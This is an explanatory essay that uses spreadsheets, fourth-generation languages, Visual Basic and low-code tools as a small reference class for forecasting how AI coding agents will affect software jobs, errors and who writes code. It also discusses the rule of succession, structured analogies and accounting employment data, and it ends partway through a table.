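# What spreadsheets, Visual Basic and low-code tools can tell us about the effects of AI coding agents

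## What were the earlier waves of end-user programming?

End-user programming is programming by people who want the result for their own work and do not make software for a living, such as an accountant who builds a budget in a spreadsheet or a teacher who builds a grade book. Since 1979, spreadsheets, fourth-generation languages, Visual Basic and low-code tools have brought it to many more people. Each spread in a separate wave, and each wave came with predictions about programmers' jobs, the quality of amateurs' programs, and who would write programs in future. The same questions now arise about coding agents, which are AI systems that take a goal and then write, run, test and revise code over many steps with little or no human help.

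One way to forecast what coding agents will do is to look at what happened in the earlier waves. A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can help to predict it, and the *base rate* is how often a given outcome occurred in that set. Four waves make a very small reference class, so forecasting from them needs some care. The three outcomes to forecast are software labour (how many people earn their living by making software, and on what terms), error rates (how often the resulting programs contain mistakes) and who writes code (how the work divides between professionals, everyone else and now machines).

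### What counts as a program, and who counts as an end user

Most people who type spreadsheet formulas would not say that they program. Jennings, in *VisiCalc 1979*, a memoir by a member of the firm that published the first personal-computer spreadsheet, argues that they are programming every time they type one. Whether that is right depends on the definition. Ko, Abraham and colleagues, in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, a survey of research on the subject, define a program as a collection of specifications that a computing device can execute and that may take variable inputs. Suppose a payroll clerk keeps an employee's weekly hours in cell A2 and the hourly rate in B2, and types this into C2:

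`=IF(A2>40, 40*B2+(A2-40)*B2*1.5, A2*B2)`

If the employee worked more than 40 hours, the formula multiplies the first 40 by the normal rate and the rest by one and a half times that rate. Otherwise, it multiplies all the hours by the normal rate. For 45 hours at $20, the cell shows 950. The clerk could have used a pocket calculator to get that answer once, but the formula also works on next week's hours, which nobody has entered yet. That makes it a program under the definition. It can also have bugs, like any other program. If the clerk types 15 instead of 1.5 and copies the formula down the column, everyone's overtime is wrong.

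Some stricter definitions require a language to be Turing-complete, which means roughly that it can express any computation. By that test, Excel formulas became programs only in December 2020, when Microsoft announced LAMBDA, a feature for defining new functions inside the formula language. Microsoft Research says LAMBDA made Excel Turing-complete. Ko and colleagues consider such requirements somewhat arbitrary, and their own definition is broad enough to include the timer on a video recorder. The broad definition seems more useful for questions about jobs and errors, because the clerk's formula determines what people get paid whether or not its language is Turing-complete.

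The same survey separates end-user programmers from professional developers by purpose. Professional developers are paid to write and maintain software for others, while end-user programmers write programs to support their own work. The distinction doesn't depend on skill. A research scientist with years of experience in C++ who writes an analysis for private use is doing end-user programming, but a beginner who designs a web page for somebody else is not. Professional developers also do end-user programming when they write throwaway code to help find a bug.

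The boundary is gradual, since there is no clear line between a program for five people and a program for fifty. The same person can also be on both sides of it. Ko and colleagues give the example of an accountant who tracks a family loan in one spreadsheet at home and shares another at work with coworkers who use it every tax season. They conclude that the label describes a task better than it describes a person, which makes any count of end-user programmers somewhat imprecise. A program can also cross the boundary, because code that someone wrote quickly for private use may turn out to be useful to others and then need testing that nobody planned for.

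### Spreadsheets, from 1979

Dan Bricklin had the idea for an electronic spreadsheet in the spring of 1978, as a student at Harvard Business School. At the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), he recalled a group exercise for which he went to the computer lab and wrote a small program in BASIC, a beginners' language, to get the figures his group needed. It took far too long, and a friend with a programmable calculator had the answer straight away. Bricklin could already program, but he had no way to do it fast enough to answer business questions.

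Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston built VisiCalc, which ran on the Apple II, an early personal computer. Campbell-Kelly (2007), in *Number Crunching without Programming*, dates the launch to May 1979. According to Power, in *A Brief History of Spreadsheets*, the first advertisement appeared that month. But Jennings says the first copy shipped on 17 October.

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each holding text, a number or a formula. A formula can refer to other cells by position, as the clerk's formula refers to A2 and B2. When someone changes a cell, the software recalculates every cell that depends on it. *The Spreadsheet* (Winograd, 1996) explains why this mattered so much in finance. A forecast goes through many versions, and on paper every changed assumption meant recalculating the figures by hand. Programs on mainframes, the large shared computers of the period, could already print tables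 that looked like ledgers. But a programmer wrote the program and an accountant supplied the data, and the gap between them was nearly impossible to bridge. In a spreadsheet, the accountant controls both the rules and the data, which are in the same grid.

This removed much of what a person had to know. Users needed no programming language beyond arithmetic and a few functions. They did not have to put instructions in order or write code to line up columns of output. They also did not have to name variables, because the grid gives every value an address. Frankston thought the grid was the key to the design, and he pointed out that it made the program less flexible and less powerful than the original plan.

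The user still had to know which quantities in the problem depended on which others, and by what rule. A spreadsheet applies a wrong rule as quickly as a right one, and users don't see the intermediate steps unless they look for them.

Later spreadsheets added some of the power that VisiCalc, the first one, had left out. Lotus 1-2-3, on the market by 1983, quickly displaced VisiCalc. Power credits it with built-in charts and database functions, names for cells, and macros. The simplest macros replay a series of keystrokes, but Lotus macros could also test conditions, jump from one step to another and display menus, which made them a general programming tool. Winograd describes local experts with a background in finance who wrote macros for their colleagues without thinking of themselves as programmers. Judged by its purpose, their work had begun to move towards professional programming, since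 other people now relied on their code.

Microsoft released Excel for the Apple Macintosh in 1985, with pull-down menus and a mouse instead of the typed commands of earlier spreadsheets. In 1993 it replaced Excel's macro language with a version of Visual Basic. Excel then included a full programming language for users who needed more than formulas, but they had to learn conventional programming to use it.

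### Fourth-generation languages, in the 1980s

Fourth-generation languages, or 4GLs, spread through offices in the same years. *A Functional Model for Fourth Generation Languages* (Fisher, 1986), a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, explains the name using the writer James Martin's numbering of language generations. The first generation is machine code, and the second is assembly language, a more readable notation for it. The third consists of standardised languages such as COBOL and BASIC, which do not depend on one make of machine. The fourth consists of "nonprocedural" languages for end users. In these, the user states the result and the software works out the steps, which a programmer using a procedural language would have to list.

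Gray's *Guide to the Selection and Use of Fourth Generation Languages* (1986), also from the Bureau, shows the difference by writing the same job in two languages. In an invented 4GL, it takes three lines, which name a file of customers, select those with postal codes above 02134 and below 02500, and print their names and addresses. The BASIC version takes 19 lines because the programmer has to open the file, read it one record at a time, check each postal code, stop at the end, handle failures and close the file.

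The 4GL user didn't have to do that housekeeping, but still had to know which file to use, what its fields were called and exactly what the condition meant. If they wanted the list to include postal code 02134, the condition would have excluded it without warning.

Fisher doubted that any 4GL was strictly nonprocedural, because statement order still mattered and nearly every product required some knowledge of how the database was arranged. Beyond a certain level of complexity, which Fisher admitted was vague, a lower-level language was usually easier to use. Still, a trained end user could often produce a formatted report in less than a day, and professionals used the same products to outline a system quickly. The tools did not help either group decide what the system should do, test it or maintain it. By 1986 hundreds of products carried the 4GL label, and Gray remarks that writers had hailed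 them as the answer to programming backlogs, which they had not turned out to be.

### Visual Basic, from 1991

By 1990, Microsoft Windows had given ordinary PCs a graphical interface, but programs for it were hard to write. *Something Pretty Right*, Lucas's history of Visual Basic, describes how programmers usually worked in C, writing a long list of cases to handle the messages that Windows sent to the program, including every request to redraw part of a window. The standard manual was more than a thousand pages long.

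Bill Gates demonstrated Visual Basic at a trade show in Atlanta on 20 May 1991, the date that Microsoft's *Happy 20th Birthday Visual Basic!* (2011) commemorates. It combined the BASIC language with a form designer that grew out of work by Alan Cooper, an independent developer. To turn the overtime rule into a Windows program, the payroll clerk would drag two text boxes, a label and a button onto a blank form, which would become the program's window. The clerk would then select the button, choose its "click" event and write a few lines of BASIC to read the hours and the rate, apply the rule and put the pay in the label. That code would run only when somebody clicked the button. The user's actions therefore determine the order in which code runs, which IEEE's *Visual BASIC* calls event-driven programming. Other companies sold ready-made parts, such as calendars and charts, that worked in the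 same designer.

Visual Basic users no longer had to know how Windows drew its screens or passed its messages. They did have to know BASIC, including variables, conditions and loops, and to plan for cases such as someone clicking the button before filling in the boxes. That is a lot more than a spreadsheet requires, and many of the people who took to Visual Basic were already programmers. Cooper told Lucas that it became a "safety net" for mainframe programmers who feared the personal computer would end their careers. Other users were closer to end-user programmers, such as the interaction designers whom Ko and colleagues list as building prototypes with it. Visual Basic's effects on jobs therefore combine what it did for newcomers with what it did for professionals.

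### Low-code tools, in the 2010s

A low-code tool is a product for building applications mainly from visual parts and settings, with little written code. The term caught on after a 2014 report by two analysts at Forrester Research, a market research firm, although one of them, Clay Richardson, hesitated to claim that they had coined it. Richardson told Sharp in *Want to excel at customer excellence?* that they had first tried "zero-code" but dropped it because none of the companies they spoke to had got rid of code. Those companies said that 80 to 90 per cent of development was visual and that a programmer wrote the rest by hand.

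Much of the visual part consists of forms and templates. O'Reilly's *Low-Code and the Democratization of Programming* explains that when a manager fills in a form to request a sales report, the entries typically complete a template for a complex database query. The database runs the query, and the manager sees a formatted table. Other products have drag-and-drop editors for phone apps or for office procedures such as approving an expense. Users no longer need to know how to write a query or lay out a screen in code, but they still need to understand their own data and procedures, and they need a programmer for anything the templates don't cover.

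This wave has no clear boundary. O'Reilly observes that Python is low-code compared with C++, and that FORTRAN was low-code compared with assembly language, so the whole history of programming could count as one long low-code movement. That definition is too broad to help much with forecasting, because it groups FORTRAN and C++, which made programmers' work easier, with the spreadsheet and its successors, which also brought in people who did not want to become programmers.

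### Coding assistants, coding agents and vibe coding

A coding assistant is an AI tool that suggests code while a person writes it. The best-known early example is GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in 2021. A programmer would type a comment describing a function, and Copilot would propose the body, which was often wrong at that stage. The programmer was still the author of the program, and read each suggestion before keeping or rejecting it.

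With a coding agent, the person hands over the whole task. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that set up their own working environment, edit files, run the program and its tests, diagnose what went wrong and try again. If a clerk needed to turn a folder of timesheets into payslips, an assistant would wait for the clerk to start typing, while an agent would write the program, run it on the timesheets, find that two of them use a different date format, fix that and report back. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

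Vibe coding is a way of using AI coding agents in which a person describes the software they want and judges the result by how it behaves, without reading the code. A professional who inspects every line can use the same agent as a clerk who doesn't look at the code. In Ge and colleagues' account of vibe coding, the person only turns needs into instructions and then accepts or rejects the results, with comments.

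So the clerk no longer has to know a programming language or where the program keeps its files. They still have to know what they want and how to check that they got it, which can be hard. A clerk who enters 45 hours at $20 an hour and sees the correct pay, $950, has checked only one case. The program may still underpay an employee who submits two timesheets for the same week, if it applies the 40-hour overtime threshold to each sheet separately.

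Riehle's *The future of vibe coding, if any* treats vibe coding as end-user programming under another name, with the one large difference that users are no longer confined to specialised environments such as Excel. A spreadsheet limited a payroll clerk to its grid, and a low-code tool limited them to its templates. An agent will also write the code that connects the payslips to the company's bank account, if the clerk asks.

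## How can a few past cases support a forecast?

Reference class forecasting grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on why people's predictions go wrong in consistent ways. Kahneman illustrated it with a project of his own. In the 1970s he and some colleagues were writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli high schools, and he asked each of them to write down how long it would take to finish. The guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert in the group how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. The group carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the textbook.

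The expert had given two very different answers to one question. His first came from thinking about the project itself, which Kahneman called the *inside view*. His second came from thinking about how similar projects had turned out, which is the *outside view*.

### The three steps

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, proposed a way of combining the two views. Suppose a publisher expects a new book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The publisher should ask how good such hunches usually are. If they pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 per cent of the time, a rough measure of their accuracy is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfection. The forecast should then keep only 0.6 of the distance between the average and the hunch:

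4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

A publisher whose hunches were worthless would forecast 4,000 for every book. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this as better practice but had not yet tested it systematically.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes the version that planners now use, which has three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
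2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, using Flyvbjerg's data on cost overruns. Of the 172 completed road projects in the data, 40 per cent had an overrun of at most 10 per cent, and 80 per cent had one of at most 32 per cent. A planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending on a road therefore adds 32 per cent to the estimate. For rail, based on 46 projects, the same risk requires an extra 57 per cent. Consultants applied that figure to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, which raised the estimate from a base cost of £255 million to £400 million. The line's promoters had budgeted about £320 million.

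The method works for roads because road projects tend to overrun for the same reasons, chiefly optimism and the wish to get a project approved. The next project is therefore likely to overrun much as earlier ones did, and the planner doesn't need to know what specifically will go wrong. The outcomes are also all in the same unit, and with 172 projects, a single disaster hardly changes the result.

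Flyvbjerg accepts that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. Software was already difficult in 2004, when the guidance for IT projects gave only a range of additions to the budget, from 10 to 200 per cent, and not a distribution.

Kahneman and Tversky suggested a way to partly solve the problem of past cases that look too different to compare: change the quantity being forecast. For example, one can compare the percentages by which projects exceeded their budgets even if the projects used different technologies and their development costs have nothing in common. For end-user programming, one could ask how often predictions that programmers would lose their jobs came true, instead of how many jobs each tool removed.

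### What changes with three to five precedents

With four waves, the second step mostly fails, because four outcomes are too few to form a distribution and give little idea of how extreme the next one could be. Suppose someone measures how much programmer employment grew in the ten years after each wave began, and later does the same for coding agents. If there is no reason in advance to expect the new wave to differ from the others, each of the five is equally likely to have the highest growth, and likewise the lowest. There is therefore a 40 per cent chance that the new figure will fall outside the range of the previous four. With 172 past roads, the equivalent chance for the next road is about 1 per cent.

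A yes-or-no question is easier. Suppose that none of the past waves cut programmer employment, which only the history can establish. What is the chance that the next one will? The observed frequency is zero, but nobody should be certain after so few cases. The *rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century, gives a less extreme answer. It starts by treating every possible value of the underlying chance, *p*, as equally likely. If each wave has a chance *p* of cutting employment, then *n* waves in a row will leave it uncut with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Values of *p* that make the actual history more probable get more weight, and the forecast is the weighted average of *p*:

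∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

That comes to 20 per cent after three waves, 17 per cent after four and 14 per cent after five.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumption, which statisticians call a *prior*. Treating all values of *p* as equally likely is equivalent to adding two imaginary waves to the record, one that cut employment and one that did not. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. It is equivalent to adding half a wave of each kind, so the formula becomes 0.5/(*n* + 1). The chance is then 12.5 per cent after three waves and 8.3 per cent after five, about 40 per cent lower than under the first prior with the same evidence.

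Both priors also imply that the first wave, with no earlier cases to go on, had a 50 per cent chance of cutting employment. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that this starting point makes the rule overstate the chance of unprecedented events. In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson replaced the rule with a family of rules in which the forecaster sets the starting probability from common sense and other reference classes. For example, a forecaster might start at 10 per cent and give that estimate the same weight as evidence from ten earlier waves, one of which cut employment.

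The table compares the three priors. The last column applies them to Flyvbjerg's roads, about 34 of which overran by more than 32 per cent.

| Prior | Imaginary cases added | No cuts in 3 waves | No cuts in 5 waves | 34 overruns in 172 roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chances equally likely | 1 yes, 1 no | 20% | 14.3% | 20.1% |
| Jeffreys | ½ yes, ½ no | 12.5% | 8.3% | 19.9% |
| One in ten | 1 yes, 9 no | 7.7% | 6.7% | 19.2% |

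The choice of prior makes almost no difference for roads, but for three waves it changes the answer by a factor of more than two, and three waves are too few to show which prior is right. Three waves without a cut would happen 86 per cent of the time if the true chance of a cut in each were 5 per cent, 51 per cent of the time if it were 20 per cent, and one time in eight even if it were 50 per cent. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* notes that the rule does especially badly when the record is short and there was already reason to expect a long wait.

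The rule also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing else about the matter. Laplace used it to calculate the probability that the Sun will rise tomorrow, but added that anyone who understood why the Sun rises should assign a much higher probability. Forecasters know something about how coding agents work and what employers do with them, so they should use that knowledge as well as the rule.

### Overlapping waves and remembered successes

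The four waves were connected, but the calculation treats them as separate trials, like tosses of a coin. Spreadsheets and fourth-generation languages spread through offices in the same years, and from 1993 Excel contained a version of Visual Basic. Computers also became cheaper throughout the period, which may have raised the demand for software enough to protect programmers' jobs in every wave. If so, the four waves are largely one observation of the effect of cheaper computers.

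Past cases carry less information when their outcomes are correlated. By a standard formula, *n* cases with a correlation of *r* between their outcomes carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases. Four waves with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as about 1.6 independent waves. Using 1.6 instead of 4 in the rule of succession raises the estimated chance of a cut from 17 to 28 per cent. Nobody knows the true correlation, so the second figure is no better founded than the first. The number of waves is also partly a choice. A historian could split spreadsheets into VisiCalc, Lotus 1-2-3 and Excel and get a longer list without learning anything new, or could count only one wave, following O'Reilly's remark that the whole history of programming might be one long low-code movement.

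How people compile the list can also bias it. Leaving out tools that few people used is reasonable, since the question is what happens when a tool spreads widely, but choosing waves by how they ended is not. People usually bring up Visual Basic in arguments about AI because programmers survived it, and anyone who chooses cases for that reason will find a base rate of zero for programmers being replaced, whatever the true rate is. Someone who fears for programmers can bias the list the other way by choosing occupations that machines did replace.

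Such a list is also more convincing than it should be, because its cases all agree. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' class standing from their first-year grades. People made essentially the same prediction from a single B as from an A and a C, but were much more confident with only the B. Three waves with the same outcome may well make a reader overconfident in the same way.

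### Structured analogies

Even if a few cases can't supply statistics, forecasters can use them as analogies, though some ways of doing this are better than others. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) suspected that people usually look for one analogy that supports their forecast and then stop. They give the example of officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, by comparing it with the port of Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

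Green and Armstrong's alternative is the *structured analogy*. An expert lists as many past cases as possible, describes how each resembles and differs from the new one, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. Someone else then uses a fixed rule to derive the forecast. In the main test, the rule was to choose the outcome matched to the most similar case.

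Structured analogies were tested on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that the experts would not recognise them. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Experts chose from three to six possible outcomes for each conflict, and guessing at random would have been right 28 per cent of the time. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32 per cent of the time. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time, and did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. Accuracy reached 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

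The 60 per cent figure rests on only 23 forecasts, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They also classed 44 forecasts as unaided judgement even though the forecasters had tried to use analogies and could think of none. Part of the gain may therefore come from differences between the people who could supply analogies and those who could not. The fixed rule still seems to have helped. In the 22 cases where experts' predictions contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25 per cent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time.

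It is not clear how much of this applies to forecasts about technology. Participants in the experiment forecast decisions by a few identifiable people, with a short list of possible outcomes, whereas the effect of coding agents on employment depends on thousands of employers over many years. Only one of the eight conflicts was mainly about a new technology, and the question was whether a manufacturer would invest in it. Structured analogies scored 38 per cent on that conflict (8 forecasts) and unaided judgement scored 36 per cent (14 forecasts), which is practically no difference.

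Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) tested forecasting from past cases more directly in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*. They forecast the annual sales of 21 products that reached the US market after 1995, including digital cameras and smartphones, from the sales curves of 23 older products, such as video recorders and cordless telephones. Their model of how products spread assumes that some people buy on their own initiative and others imitate earlier buyers. They gave every method the eventual size of the market, which a real forecaster would have had to estimate.

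Even with that help, the typical error was about half of a product's average annual sales. Forecasts based on the single most similar older product were off by an average of 65 per cent, not significantly better than the 69 per cent from an older product picked at random. Averaging the five most similar products reduced the error to 53 per cent, and using all 23 did no better. When Goodwin and colleagues picked older products at random, most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five or six.

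This is inconsistent with one result from the conflicts study, where relying on the most similar case beat every attempt to pool all the cases. For a technology forecast, the electronics result seems the better guide, and research on investment gives it some support. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer found that a reference class of analogies worked better for private-equity decisions than a few analogies the decision-maker already knew well. So it would be a mistake to pick the wave that looks most like coding agents and ignore the others.

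Goodwin and colleagues also found that imitation had become a stronger force, so newer products tended to spread faster than older ones. A forecaster in 1995 could not have learned this by choosing older products more carefully. Coding agents could easily spread faster than earlier tools too, because they reach users through computers and internet connections those users already have.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

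AI forecasters have argued for years about what past cases can show. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had urged people to take the outside view more often, but in *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) he recommended that they stop using the term. It originally meant reference class forecasting, but he found that it had come to cover trend extrapolation, deference to experts, distrust of anything that sounds weird, and plain intuition. He guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses involved a reference class at all. In his view, the other methods were trusted because of experiments that had not tested them. He had no objection to reference classes, or to most of the other methods in the right place, but wanted people to name the one they were using. His list of replacement terms included analogy, which he described as a reference class "with lower standards".

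Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, agreed about the misuse and proposed a test. If the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should not call it an outside view. He pointed out that the experiments that favour the outside view involved new cases of the same kind as the past ones, such as predicting how late people will be with this year's Christmas presents from how late they were in earlier years. He distinguished this from picking five "relevant" historical events that all had the same outcome and declaring that a sixth belongs with them.

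Yudkowsky had made a related argument in *The Outside View's Domain*, an imaginary dialogue with Plato. A character called Phaecrinon points out that the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had no earlier landings to count and succeeded by calculating how the parts would behave. Phaecrinon also argues that people who disagree about a mechanism can at least test their predictions, but sees no way to settle a dispute between two people who each find a different reference class obvious. Plato replies at the end that two people who reason about mechanisms may agree on something foolish.

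Others in the discussion thought Yudkowsky's distinction was one of degree. Even the claim that this Christmas resembles the last ten is a judgement, though a much easier one. Another reply was that people reason so badly about the causes of complicated social events that a rough comparison with past cases can still be an improvement. Participants in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments also had many possible classes of past cases to choose from, and the best forecasters still did well.

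Later reviewers of Kokotajlo's post defended the phrase. One observed that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", but nobody proposes dropping those words. Another still found it useful to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by his advice, but said the case for banning the phrase should depend on whether doing so had helped or harmed real conversations, and he asked for examples.

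Coding agents probably fail Yudkowsky's test, which matters more here than the choice of words. In every earlier wave, a person worked out the rules the program would follow, but people using agents often don't. Figures such as 17 per cent are therefore best read as the result of an analogy, and they should be open to large revisions in light of evidence about how agents work.

In a 2023 interview quoted by Conversable Economist, an economics blog, Kahneman suggested trying more than one reference class. If the classes give similar results, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. Similar results only count as support if the classes are properly different. The rule of succession gives a 17 per cent chance of a cut in programmer employment using all four waves and 25 per cent using only spreadsheets and low-code tools, but the second class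 is part of the first. A class from outside software would be a better check. If its base rate were very different, the forecaster would have to work out which class coding agents resemble more, which depends on how the agents do the work.

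## What did spreadsheets do to bookkeeping and accounting jobs?

Spreadsheets automated part of the work of bookkeepers and accountants, much as coding agents now automate part of the work of software developers. In the best-known account of what happened to those jobs, the American economics podcast *Planet Money* found that since 1980 the United States had lost about 400,000 jobs for bookkeeping and accounting clerks and gained about 600,000 for accountants. A hopeful reading is that the spreadsheet created more jobs than it destroyed.

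Both figures are roughly right, but they are weaker evidence of what spreadsheets did to these jobs than they seem. Most of the increase in accountants only kept pace with the growing workforce, and most of the fall in clerks probably came after 2000, by which time spreadsheets had been on sale for two decades.

### Where the figures come from

Kestenbaum and Goldstein (2015) told the story of the electronic spreadsheet in *Episode 606* of *Planet Money*. Their written summary has no figures, only the remark that the spreadsheet created some jobs and destroyed others. The economist Tim Harford also gives the numbers in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, crediting them to the podcast, and explains that 1980 was VisiCalc's first full year on sale. The comparison presumably ends in 2013 or 2014, shortly before the broadcast.

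*How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, a short radio piece by Goldstein, explains why accountants might have gained. Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant, was the first registered owner of VisiCalc. Changes that could take him a day on paper now took seconds, and clients began to ask more questions, such as what would happen if they hired more people, charged a little less or borrowed more money. Accountants spent less time on arithmetic and more on questions that had previously taken too long to answer.

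The difference between 600,000 and 400,000 matters for a forecast because people use the two numbers as a precedent. Harford, though, doubts that it matters much, since automation sometimes creates jobs and sometimes destroys them.

### Testing the figures

The loss of 400,000 clerk jobs by about 2014 fits well with the estimates in *Expertise*, a 2025 study of American occupations by the economists Autor and Thompson. The study estimates that 1.62 million people worked as bookkeepers or accounting clerks in 1980 and 1.11 million in 2018, a drop of about 510,000.

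IPUMS USA's *Codes and Frequencies* lists 11,239 accountants and auditors in a 1 per cent sample of the 1980 census, which implies about 1.12 million nationwide, including some who were out of work. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a Bloomberg analysis in which the number of accountants fell by 340,000 in five years, to 1.6 million. The gain since 1980 therefore depends heavily on the end year. It was about 820,000 at the start of those five years and 480,000 at the end. *Planet Money*'s figure of 600,000 lies between the two.

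The whole workforce was growing too. The Census Bureau's *Detailed Occupation of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force by Sex* (1984) lists 104.1 million people in the labour force in 1980, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by detailed occupation, 2010 and projected 2020* lists 143.1 million jobs in 2010. These figures suggest growth of roughly 37 per cent, although one is a count of workers and the other of jobs. The table compares *Planet Money*'s figures with what would have happened if each occupation had grown at that rate.

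| | Number in 1980 | *Planet Money*'s change | Change at the workforce's rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62m | −0.40m | +0.61m | −1.01m |
| Accountants and auditors | 1.12m | +0.60m | +0.42m | +0.18m |
| Both | 2.74m | +0.20m | +1.03m | −0.83m |

On this comparison, a growing economy would have produced about 70 per cent of the new accounting jobs anyway, and there were about a million fewer clerks than that growth would have produced. The hopeful reading is correct that the two occupations together gained jobs, 200,000 of them, but it is wrong about their share of the workforce, which fell from about 2.6 per cent to 2.1.

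### How much was due to spreadsheets

Much of the fall in clerks came long after accountants had adopted spreadsheets, which makes it harder to attribute the fall to them. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly series *Employed full time*, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1,112,000 in 2000, when the series starts, to 830,000 in 2014. That loss of 282,000 is about 70 per cent of the 400,000 reported by *Planet Money*, even though the series leaves out part-time and self-employed clerks. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants were able to throw away their paper pads once Lotus 1-2-3 reached the market, which was in the early 1980s.

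The timing of the later job losses fits accounting packages better than spreadsheets. Spreadsheets recalculate budgets, but clerks spent much of their day recording transactions and reconciling bank statements. Firms automated this work with accounting packages, which post each invoice to the right account and match it with the payment. The Conference Board's *Decline in office and administrative support work* found that jobs for financial clerks fell by 10.3 per cent between 2012–16 and 2017–21, and attributed this to integrated systems that had automated the bookkeeping. Spreadsheets may still have had a delayed effect, since firms take time to reorganise, and growth in the workforce may have hidden some earlier losses.

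Automation of accounting also began long before VisiCalc. *Predicting AI job exposure*, a 2026 essay by the technology analyst Evans, lists a century of it, from calculating machines and punch cards through mainframes and databases to spreadsheets and cloud software. The number of accountants rose throughout, so its rise after 1979 is weak evidence about the effect of spreadsheets in particular.

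Evans also points to regulatory changes that created new accounting requirements and a one-off surge in the hiring of certified public accountants. For example, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, required American public companies to report on their internal financial controls. Companies would have needed accountants for this work even without spreadsheets.

Changing job titles are another problem. "Accountants and auditors" is a fairly stable category in the census, as Evans notes, but the categories for related finance jobs appear and disappear. "Billing, posting and calculating machine operator" was a census occupation for a decade or so, and many of these workers may have kept doing much the same work under another title after it disappeared. Accountants kept their title while their work changed. If a firm promotes a bookkeeper to accountant, the statistics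 show one fewer bookkeeper and one more accountant, though nobody has lost a job. Comparisons with the years before 1980 are even harder, because the 1980 census used a completely different classification. To compare it with 1970, the Census Bureau had to recode the original job descriptions of about 120,000 people.

These data don't isolate the effect of spreadsheets, so any estimate of their share is a judgement. If the number of accountants would otherwise have grown in line with the workforce, at most 180,000 of the 600,000 extra jobs, or 30 per cent, need another explanation, and regulation and other software also contributed to those. For clerks, the full-time series leaves about 120,000 of the 400,000 lost jobs, also 30 per cent, for the years before 2000, when accounting packages and mainframes also had an effect. A reasonable guess is that spreadsheets account for between a tenth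 and a third of each change. Their share could be higher if they stopped firms from hiring more clerks in the 1980s, since jobs that were never created don't count as losses.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

The split between clerks and accountants still needs explaining, whichever software caused it. Autor and Thompson have a theory of why automation shrinks some jobs and expands others. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do every task in the bundle that machines can't. Some of the tasks need more expertise than others, meaning more training or specialised knowledge, and a worker can do any task up to his or her own level. The argument has three steps:

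1. The hardest task left to people determines who can do the job.
2. If software takes over the easier tasks, workers spend more of their time on the harder ones. They produce more of what few others can do, so their pay rises. Fewer people are able to do the job as it now stands, so employment falls.
3. If software takes over the expert tasks, people who could not do them can now take the job. Employment rises, and competition from the newcomers pushes pay down.

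In the mathematical version, step 2 is weaker. Tasks that need expertise lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and machines can do all of them up to some level, *I*. Take a job whose hardest task is at 0.6. As *I* rises from 0.3 towards 0.6, pay goes up and the number of workers stays the same, so employment falls only in comparison with other jobs. When *I* reaches 0.6, anyone can do the remaining work, so pay drops suddenly to the level of unskilled work and employment jumps.

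*Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay by Autor and Thompson for a wider audience, illustrates the theory with two occupations that were both largely routine in 1980. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the complicated reconciliations and problem-solving. Handheld scanners and stock systems took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left them mainly counting stock and filling shelves. The table gives the essay's estimates, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation.

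| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
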